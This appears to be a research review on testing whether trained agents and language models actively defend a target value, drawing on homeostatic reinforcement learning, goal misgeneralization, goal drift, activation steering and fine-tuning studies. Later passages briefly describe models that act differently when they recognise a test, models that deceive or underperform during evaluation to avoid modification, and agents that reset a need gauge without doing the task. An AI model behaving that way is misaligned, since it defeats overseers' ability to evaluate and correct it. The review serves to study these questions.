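The experiment also needs two null models. One is a random policy that fetches each item with a probability of one in three. The other is a fixed action sequence that replays a recorded day of A's movements whatever happens. Both collect about 1 unit a day, so their stores also settle near 10.

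With the weights frozen, the researchers then run five tests, returning to the original conditions after each:

1. Remove 5 units from the store once.
2. Double the leak to 20% a day and leave it there.
3. Make food free by placing all 30 items at the nest.
4. Force the store up to 15 and hold it there, whatever the agent eats.
5. Block the usual route, so that every item is 6 steps further away.

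The table gives the predicted store, with the units of food collected per day in brackets. The first test's values are for after three days, and the other tests' values are for where each agent ends up.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B | Random policy | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| 5 units removed | 9.6 (1.3) | 6.3 (1) | 6.3 (1) | 6.3 (1) |
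| Leak doubled | 9.1 (1.8) | 5 (1) | 5 (1) | 5 (1) |
| Food free | 10 (1) | 30 (3) | 10 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Store held at 15 | 15 (0) | 15 (1) | 15 (1) | 15 (1) |
| Route blocked | 10 (1) | 4 (0.4) | 10 (1) | 0 (0) |

All four stores recover after the removal, but A collects all it can at first and returns to within half a unit of 10 in under three days. The others take 23 days because they rely only on a smaller leak. Doubling the leak separates A from the rest more clearly. A collects 80% more food and loses less than a tenth of its store, while B doesn't change its behavior and loses half.

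When B doesn't have to walk for food, it triples its intake, but this moves the store away from 10, so it isn't compensatory effort. To run this test, researchers have to put the food visibly closer to B. Deleting the walking penalty from B's reward isn't enough. A frozen policy doesn't receive its reward unless the designers made it an input, so B would behave exactly as before.

Holding the store at 15 is like Jessen's control of temperature in goats, because the agent's effort can no longer change the variable that drives it. The test also checks whether the agent responds to a store that is too high, since an agent that had only learned to avoid starvation might do well when the leak doubled but still keep foraging at 15.

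Blocking the route does not by itself show that A is defending its store. A's store stays at 10 while B's falls to 4, but the random policy's store also stays at 10 because that policy ignores distance. A's extra walking isn't good evidence either, since the random policy's trips also get longer. A better test would block the route and hold the store first at 7 and then at 13. A should make the detour for all 30 items at 7 and for none at 13, while each of the others should collect the same amount both times.

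### Agents whose set point is known

Physiologists can't look up an animal's true set point to check their tests. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, researchers choose the set point themselves and build it into the reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the fulfilment of a bodily need. A drive function D measures how far the internal state x is from the set point x*, for example D(x) = (x − x*)², and the reward for each step is the reduction in drive:

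reward = D(x now) − D(x next)

If the set point is 10, going from 6 to 8 earns a reward of 16 − 4 = 12, and going from 8 to 10 earns only 4. Eating more, to reach 12, gives a reward of −4. The same meal therefore earns more when the agent is hungrier, and its reward is negative when the agent is already full.

An agent that maximises this reward also minimises its deviations from the set point, provided that it values later rewards less than earlier ones. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1, the total reward is

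D(x₀) − (1 − γ)[D(x₁) + γD(x₂) + γ²D(x₃) + …]

The agent can't change its starting drive, D(x₀), so it can increase the total only by keeping later drives small. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, as *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) points out. An agent could then neglect its store for most of an episode and refill it just before the end.

In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards and found that rewarding the reduction in drive worked best. According to Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, they also found that a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. This is the contrast between A and B.

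Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, tested such agents with frozen weights. Each agent had an energy level with a set point of 0, and died if the level reached 1 or −1. It lost 0.05 units at every step. It could rest or try one of three feeding places, only one of which had food. A correct choice yielded 0.12 units nine times out of ten. The food had a 1% chance of moving at each step, so it moved about 20 times in a full run of 2,000 steps. The agent could not see where the food was.

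An agent that received its energy level, last action and last reward quickly learned to survive for the full 2,000 steps. Agents that received only their energy level and last action also survived longer than the baseline, which received only its energy level and survived only when the food happened to stay in one place. These agents did better when they received their last four energy readings instead of one. All the improved agents had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory because the baseline also lacked information about its last action.

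Passive balance could not explain 2,000 steps of survival, because the energy loss is the same at every level and so there is no settling point. An agent that never found food would starve after 20 steps, and one that always chose the right place would die of overeating after about 17. An agent that ate at random, at exactly the average rate needed to replace its losses, would drift out of bounds after about 300 steps on average. The surviving agents must have adjusted their eating to their energy level.

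However, the food also moved during training, so Yoshida's test did not involve a new kind of disturbance. Researchers could add one by raising the energy loss from 0.05 to 0.07 per step. To stay in balance, the agent would then have to choose the right place on about 65% of steps instead of 46%. If it did so with frozen weights, that would be better evidence that it was defending its energy level and had not just learned a suitable rhythm of eating and resting.

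Homeostatic agents could also show how often the tests give wrong answers. One team could train agents with set points of 8, 10 and 12, along with agents like B that have none, and a second team could test them without knowing which was which. The testers might, for example, get the proposed Agent A's set point wrong. They would correctly calculate a gain of 0.9 from its food collection under the original and doubled leaks. But the line through those two points reaches zero effort at 11.1, so by Mitchell and colleagues' definition A's set point is 11.1, although its reward specifies 10.

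A known set point in the reward also doesn't guarantee that the trained policy reaches it, so this can only be checked from a record of the agent's levels. Laurencon and colleagues gave an agent two continuously draining resources, with set points of 1 and 2. The agent began with very little of either and at first ran out of both while it explored. After 14,000 iterations its levels were close to the two set points, so training had largely succeeded.

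### What can an agent without memory do?

A policy that has no memory and sees only the store must respond the same way whenever the store is at a given level. A therefore cannot keep its store at 10 when the leak doubles, because at 10 it would still collect 1 unit a day while the leak took 2. The store falls to 9.1, where the shortage produces enough extra foraging to match the leak. This is the load error of proportional control. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that climbs a slope below its intended speed for the same reason.

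A recurrent policy can do better because it can keep the running total that integral control needs, and so return the store to 10 while collecting 2 units a day. A short record of the past may be enough even without a running total. If a policy has a record that the store held 10 units yesterday and that it collected 1, and the store now holds 9, it can calculate that the leak took 2. It can then collect that much, which is feedforward based on an inferred load. The doubled-leak test does not distinguish these two methods, since the store returns to 10 either way.

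Adding an integrator helped trained agents control simulated electrical equipment. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, trained agents to hold a power supply's voltage steady while its load varied. They trained 550 agents of a standard design and 550 whose networks could also send part of their output to an integrator. With the load held constant, the best standard agent had an average error penalty of 0.0528. The best agent with an integrator scored 0.0273, about the same as a conventional controller with integral action (0.0276).

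This is a 48% reduction, slightly less than the "up to 52%" in the paper's abstract. The integrator also made training less reliable, and some of those agents performed very badly.

Weber and colleagues also found errors in a second task, in which agents controlled the current in a motor without outside disturbance. They attribute such errors to imperfect approximation and limited training time. A trained agent may therefore settle slightly off its target before anyone disturbs it, so researchers should subtract this offset before calculating a load error.

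The form of the reward can contribute to the offset. With a squared penalty, an agent that is 1 unit from its target loses 1 point, but one that is 0.1 units away loses only 0.01, so it gains little by removing the last of the error. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) addresses this by adding an integral term to the reward.

Memory makes integral control possible, but training may not produce a version that works outside the simulator. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, trained a network in simulation to control the tilt of a small drone aircraft, then flew the real one. The network received recent measurements and a running total of its errors. In the simulator it used that total to reduce lasting errors, but in real flight a steady error remained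 between the aircraft's actual and intended angles. The researchers tried several remedies, including different integrators and rewards, but none removed the error completely.

They could fully compensate for the error, though, by estimating it and adding the estimate to the angle they requested. The network was evidently still steering towards a value that depended on the request, so the lasting error did not mean that it had no target.

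If a policy that supposedly has no memory returns exactly to 10 under an unfamiliar leak, the most likely explanation is that one of its inputs reveals the leak. For example, a forager that could see how fast its store was falling would have enough information to offset the leak.

### Over what timescale does the agent compensate?

An agent can respond to a disturbance within one episode, improve over several episodes by remembering earlier ones, or change through further training. These are different abilities, and the doubled-leak test can give a different result for each. The next table shows the predicted store for A with and without memory, and for B.

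| When the store is measured | A without memory | A with memory | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the first episode | 9.1 | 10, after an initial fall | 5 |
| Early in later episodes, with memory kept | 9.1 | 10 | 5 |
| After further training with the doubled leak | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The last row shows why the weights need to be frozen. Training penalises A for every day its store is below 10, so its weights keep changing until it has learned to collect 2 units a day at that level. Training thus acts as slow integral control, even on a policy that can't do integral control itself. B's store stays at 5 because its reward doesn't depend on the store. If researchers left training on during the test, they would be testing the policy, reward and training procedure together, and might credit the policy with an ability it lacks.

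To separate the first two rows, researchers can run the same test for several episodes, clearing the agent's memory between episodes for one group of copies and keeping it for another. If both groups take equally long to recover in every episode, the agent isn't carrying over anything useful. Clearing the memory of a recurrent network means resetting its internal state. For a language-model agent, it could also mean deleting notes from earlier sessions.

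Memory can also spoil a later test. If A remembers the doubled leak when the researchers restore the original one, it may keep collecting 2 units a day for a while, and its store will rise above 10. An observer could mistake this for a higher target. Clearing the memory after each test avoids the problem.

### Does failure mean that the agent has no target?

An agent may have a target but lack the skill to reach it. In *React to Surprises* (2025), a recurrent policy learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. It worked well with poles of most masses but became unstable with very light ones. This failure showed the limits of the policy's skill, so it does not show that the policy lacked the target of keeping light poles upright.

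In the forager experiment, the removal test also checks A's skill. If A collects 3 units a day when its store is at 5, it can collect the 1.8 that the doubled leak requires. There is no such check on B, which never had a reason to fetch distant food. One solution is to train both agents to fetch items at any distance and find their way around obstacles before giving them their separate rewards. The researchers would have to make sure that this first stage had not left lasting preferences, since Brown and Young's agents kept some from their first stage of training.

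Effort can also help distinguish a lack of skill from the lack of a target. A clumsy agent with a target should forage more, or at least differently, when its store is low, even if it finds nothing. B's foraging should not change with its store.

The store may also fall because food takes too much effort to reach. Suppose a third agent, C, earns reward for closeness to 10 but loses reward for walking. When the leak doubles, the extra food it needs is further away, so C may let its store fall to 7. As with a person who lowers the heating to save money, this doesn't show that the target has changed. Researchers can check by doubling the leak and putting the food at the nest. C should then stay close to 10, while B would eat everything and end up at 15. The random policy would fall to 5.

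Agents that are penalised for movement may also plan ahead. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) studied simulated foragers that minimised a combination of homeostatic error and a movement penalty, and found planning strategies when resources were sparse. A forager that expects a long trip might fill its store to 13 before it leaves, although its set point is 10. A measurement taken then would overestimate the set point, so researchers should average over whole trips.

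### Does success mean that it has one?

An agent can also compensate for a disturbance without measuring the variable, because it learned a suitable response in training. Bøhn and colleagues found an example in their drone. The simulator had exaggerated the twisting force from the propeller, and the network had learned to counteract it, which would have looked like successful control in the simulator. On the real aircraft the force was weaker, so the network overcorrected and the drone rolled more slowly to the left than to the right. When they trained a new network without the force, the drone rolled more evenly.

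Warning signals can produce similar responses. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated animal that learned to shiver when a bell announced the cold, before its temperature had dropped. This helped it stay near its set point, but if a researcher rang the bell before every test, they would not learn how the animal responds to an unexpected chill. Researchers should likewise test the foragers without warning, and sometimes give the warning with no test after it.

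New disturbances are therefore more informative than ones from training. If A trained with leaks between 5% and 15%, a leak of 20% is new only in size. Researchers could also have another animal steal from the store, or halve the energy in each food item without changing how it looks. *Learning-based control of a single-DOF Aero system* (2026) reports 100 simulations that added a new disturbance, made from waves of random size and frequency, without retraining the policy. The system still followed its intended path well. But the learned policy only supplemented a conventional controller, so the result does not show how much the policy could have done alone.

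A further test is to give the agent a new way to compensate. Researchers could teach A to open doors in a separate task that has nothing to do with food, then put its food behind a door. If A opens the door when its store is at 7 and leaves it shut at 13, a memorised foraging route can't explain its behaviour. But the new method must be within the agent's abilities. A frozen policy trained without levers has no basis for pressing one to get food, unless the agent can discover what the lever does during the test and remember it.

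A language model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and monitoring may not reveal this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Even an agent that passes every test may be defending something other than the variable the researchers had in mind. A observes its store through a gauge that always matched the store in training. Researchers can find out which of the two A defends by making the gauge read 3 units too high. If A controls the gauge reading, its store should fall to 7.3 while the gauge shows 10.3. If the store stays at 10, A must have another way of sensing it, perhaps by keeping track of its meals. B's store should also stay at 10, but only because B ignores the gauge.

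The difference matters most when the agent can change the reading directly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* studies agents that can reset their needs without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. If the foragers had trained with a button that set the gauge to 10, an agent that defended the reading could press it and let its store run down. In ordinary tests, without the button, it would still seem to defend its energy because it would have to eat to keep the reading at 10.

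## What have experiments on trained networks shown?

Researchers have disturbed trained networks by changing their environment, their internal activity while they ran, or their weights. They usually did this to answer other questions, and each experiment covers only some of the tests that the two foragers would face.

### Was the CoinRun agent heading for a place?

The agent that goes to a coin's usual place after the coin has moved comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward when it reaches the coin. During training, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Afterwards, they put it in random places.

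To check whether the agent was defending a position beside the wall, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. An agent defending that position should have stopped there or come back, but this one went through and kept moving right all 114 times that it reached the wall. Its usual end point was therefore a settling point, which it reached because it moved right until the level ended. A weakness of the test is that training levels ended as soon as the agent touched the coin, so the agent had never needed to stop or turn back and may not have learned how.

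The training method includes a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. A researcher who looked inside the trained system and took that peak for a stored target would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stay there, because the agent's actions did not follow the critic's estimate.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023) shows why such a baseline matters. Its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the second figure, the first might suggest an agent that seeks the coin but often fails. The difference could plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and it did run straight past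 coins.

Small changes in training can change what an agent pursues. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere. But in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained in randomly varied grid worlds still learned the wrong goal. They did better when training concentrated on levels where they fell far short of the best possible score.

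Experimenters can find out which feature an agent follows by separating features that went together in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was mainly following colour. Brown and Young's agents instead generalised more by shape. When an agent's two training goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change its final preferences considerably. Experimenters therefore can't identify the controlled variable from the rewards alone.

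Langosco and colleagues also tried a statistical method on paths through a small grid. They calculated how likely each path would be if the agent were trying to reach some square, and how likely it would be if the agent followed an arbitrary rule. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a path where the agent got stuck after the starting point changed. The method can identify efficient routes, but it can't show whether the agent would find another route if someone blocked the first.

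### Holding a quantity at a stated value

Researchers can give a language model its target in words, so they know what it is supposed to defend. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, asked two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a number near a target for 100 steps. At each step the model could add any amount or nothing, and then the number changed at random:

new level = old level + amount added + random change

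The random change was a whole number from −5 to 3, so on average the level fell by 1. The model lost points if the level was more than 10 units from its target.

Both models largely succeeded in all this. They must have adjusted how much they added based on the current level. As with Yoshida's agents, passive balance can't explain their success. Adding exactly 1 unit at every step would replace the average loss, but the random changes would typically leave the level about 26 units from the target by the end.

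When the models had to control two independent numbers, they often failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers near their targets for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second number, which was already too high, and that number finished 227 units above its target. In another run, the second number finished 10,978 units too high, while the first was only 3 units from its target. Near the end of that run, adding 320 units earned 320 points and incurred a penalty of more than 100,000. The model's own actions drove the number away from its target, whereas weak control would have let it drift.

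Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have begun to copy their own recent actions. Experimenters could test this by hiding the earlier steps, which a model does not need for the task. They could also make the average loss 3 units instead of 1, to see whether a model adapts to a lasting change in load. Both models date from 2024, so their failures are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

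### How much of its ability does a model use?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate a lack of skill from a lack of effort with this score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

The score resembles the effectiveness of regulation in lizards, except that a score of 1 means that the model fully uses its own abilities, not that it performs perfectly. To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately. Suppose a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 centimetres on average, and full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17.4. If the model gets 16.6, its score is (16.6 − 15)/(17.4 − 15), or 0.67.

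Everitt and colleagues tested several models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one.

Two parts of the study resemble disturbance tests. In one, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on this task, although neither was perfect. In the other, a tower fell partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Rebuilding after this displacement is compensatory effort. Models that rebuilt more also tended to have higher goal-directedness scores.

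A low score may reflect a tendency to limit effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage extra measurements. Models did better when encouraged to try harder, but still fell far short of what they could have achieved. Counting repeated measurements can also overstate persistence, because weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated the same action.

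### Taking over a drifted portfolio

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested language models as investment managers. They instructed each model to maximise profit, then sent it messages during the simulation urging it to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini gradually moved money into low-emission stocks, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The messages never made the newer models deviate, so this result alone doesn't show how they would respond to a deviation.

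After GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the profit goal, the researchers gave its portfolio and the record of its decisions to newer models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal within ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further away from it.

A harder version told the models to cut emissions first and maximise profit later. GPT-4o-mini managed the portfolio through the first phase and for ten steps after it should have switched to profit, and then another model took over for ten steps. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently eliminated the drift in that time. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the stocks already in the portfolio.

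Part of their apparent recovery was therefore passive. When all the money is invested, the drift score is the share held in the wrong stocks. Suppose a portfolio has 10 units in the wrong stocks, and the model invests 1 new unit in the right ones at each step. After ten steps, the drift score has fallen from 1 to 0.5, even though the model has sold nothing. The model would have bought the profitable stocks anyway, so only selling the wrong ones would be compensatory effort.

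Some failures came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini often failed to fully correct the portfolio until the instructions stated that its budget included stocks it already held. A tester who used only the first wording might have concluded that the model defended the profit goal weakly.

The takeover combined two disturbances, because the new model inherited a displaced portfolio and could also see the record of bad decisions at every step. Arike and colleagues, who introduced the trading simulation in *Technical Report* (2025), found evidence that models become more prone to repeat patterns as that record grows. Giving a model the drifted portfolio without the record would show whether it can correct a displacement when nothing encourages it to repeat the mistake.

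Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself, from profit to low emissions, after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before it acts usually switched too. The portfolios alone don't show whether the models that didn't switch were defending profit strongly or may have been copying their earlier decisions. Experimenters could move these models' money into low-emission stocks, which would help to show which.

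### Steering a model off its topic

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems get more capable, because a system with other aims may still benefit from behaving well. Researchers can get a different kind of evidence by disturbing a network's internal activity.

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used activation steering to boost a concept inside language models while the models explained unrelated subjects. The boost continued at every step of the response, so it was a sustained disturbance. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while the researchers boosted a concept related to body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then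 wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its second attempt was mostly about probability but still included an irrelevant law of optics.

Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses, so the restarts were a response to the steering.

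These figures don't show that restarting helps. The last attempt was better in only about half of the restarts. If a model made two attempts of the same average quality, the second would also be better up to half of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues also gave the off-topic beginnings of steered responses to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in only 2 to 3% of cases. Off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a correction without the model detecting steering, as one would expect from feedback control.

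To see whether the model resists steering after a restart, McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text from 447 cases. They scored each for relevance:

- With no on-topic text before it, the average score was 8.7.
- After a passage of ordinary on-topic text, it was 30.4.
- In the text that followed the model's own correction, it was 54.5.

They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But they count a case as recovery when the last attempt scored higher than the first. If they chose the 447 cases this way, they had already selected corrections that worked, which gave those corrections an advantage over the other two kinds of text. A fairer comparison would generate several new continuations from each restart and score all of them.

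McKenzie and colleagues also switched off 26 internal features that seemed to be associated with self-correction. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, whereas switching off random features did not reduce successful recoveries. The 26 features contributed to self-correction, but most restarts did not depend on them.

Recovery was most common when the boost was of intermediate strength. Weaker boosts barely changed the topic, so there was little to correct, and stronger ones made the text repetitive or incoherent.

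The number of restarts is a poor measure of control. When McKenzie and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. The count also misses responses in which a model returns to the topic without announcing a correction.

### When one layer makes up for another

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds a list of numbers to a running total. When researchers remove one layer, later layers sometimes compensate, an effect they call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show why an unchanged output is ambiguous. Suppose an early layer normally contributes 5. A later layer could always subtract whatever the early layer contributes, so the output is 0 both before and after the removal. Or it could normally contribute nothing but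 add 5 when the early layer is missing, so the output is 5 both times. The later layer replaces what was lost only in the second case. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to record what the later layer contributes before and after the removal.

Some self-repair is passive. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to normalisation, a step that divides the running total by its overall size. Suppose the total contains 6 units of support for the right answer, 2 of them from one layer, and 8 units in an unrelated direction. Its size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the support after normalisation is 0.6. Without that layer, the support is 4 and the size is about 8.9, which gives 0.45. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the support would have fallen to 0.4, so normalisation makes up for about a quarter of the loss, even though it does not depend on which answer is right.

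Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even when nothing had been removed, layers in five of the seven model families they studied tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. Normalisation alone can't explain this, because the pattern was absent early in training. In one model it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

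They then scaled one layer's contribution from zero to double its usual size, and the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with it. Beyond double, the next layer's ability to correct began to weaken, as expected of an effector near its limit. When they removed the contribution completely, some layers, mostly early ones, pushed in the direction of the missing contribution. This looks like the second case in the toy model, but their measure compares only the directions of two contributions, so even a tiny push would count.

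A closer analysis showed that the next layer cancelled roughly all of any small change to some parts of the contribution, and amplified small changes to other parts by about half. Cancelling a change completely keeps that part of the running total at its previous value, which could be zero or something useful.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several interpretations of a word and the next removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this directly. Their experiments are good evidence of active opposition. To show that the network defends a particular value, researchers would have to disturb several earlier layers in different ways and check whether that value stays the same.

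### Do fine-tuned models spring back?

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples to make it safer or more helpful. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models are elastic and tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. This would be worrying if it were a defence of that behaviour.

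The main experiment fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Performance fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The initial fall, which Ji and colleagues call a rebound, happened only while they trained the models on opposing data. Unlike a stretched spring, which returns when released, a fine-tuned model stays as it is when training stops, because nothing changes its weights. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to further training in the opposite direction, not that they return on their own after the first round.

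The slowing is not good evidence of a defended value either, because an unregulated variable in the running model also moves quickly at first and slows as it approaches its new resting value. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could check whether performance levels off at the pretrained model's score or at the score of the negative examples. They could also see whether further training on neutral text moves the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

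Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a language model as a way of compressing its training data. In their theory, the model learns an average of its datasets, weighted by size. Suppose 20% of the answers in 9,900 pretraining texts are refusals, and a developer adds 100 texts that are all refusals. The average rises to 20.8%. If the developer then adds 100 texts with no refusals, it falls to about 20.6%. The theory also predicts that further training disturbs the model's fit to a small dataset more than its fit to a large one. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same force.

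This theory describes a settling point, because the resting value is a balance between datasets that moves whenever their sizes change, and no effector responds to a deviation. The theory also explains why more pretraining would strengthen the pull towards pretrained behaviour, just as a larger inflow has more influence on a lake. But it treats all the data as if the model learned them together, although the fine-tuning data come last. A few thousand fine-tuning examples can noticeably change a model trained on trillions of words.

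One result doesn't fit the simplest settling-point model, in which a variable that starts higher stays higher. The networks with the most positive training started with the best scores but ended with worse scores than the others after negative training. The networks must therefore have differed in something besides their starting scores. Perhaps more practice with one kind of text also made the opposite kind easier to learn, which would not require a target.

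Ji and colleagues also report that training a model back towards an earlier stage is easier than training it forward. They collected answers from models at different stages of fine-tuning, then trained the later models on the earlier models' answers and vice versa. The training error was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier models' answers may have been easier for any model to predict. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would test this.

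A model trained on fixed texts cannot defend its weights, because nothing it does affects what it learns next. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers influence how its weights change, so it could answer in ways that protect its present behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* mentions cases where models behaved deceptively or underperformed during evaluation, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. A model that did this more as training pushed harder against its behaviour would be showing compensatory effort.

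### Which tests did each experiment run?

The comparisons in the table include null models as well as runs without the disturbance.

| Experiment | Comparison | One-time push | Lasting change | Effort measured | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Invisible coin | None | Coin moved, wall opened | Direction of travel | Settling point at the end of the level |
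| Brown and Young | None | None | New pairs of objects | None | Consistent preferences, defence untested |
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | None | Random changes | None | Amount added | One value defended, control often lost with two |
| Everitt and colleagues | Random choices | Fallen tower | Some actions replaced at random | Measuring and rebuilding | Partial pursuit of a stated goal |
| Menon and colleagues | Runs without a drifted start | Drifted portfolio | Pressure and old decisions | Buying and selling | Goal defended by GPT-5.1, less reliably by most others |
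| McKenzie and colleagues | No steering | Off-topic beginning | Steering | Restarts | Weak feedback from the text |
| Patrawala and colleagues | Unrelated layers | One layer scaled up or down | None | Next layer's response | Active opposition, defended value unknown |
| Ji and colleagues | None | None | Training on opposing data | None | Settling point |
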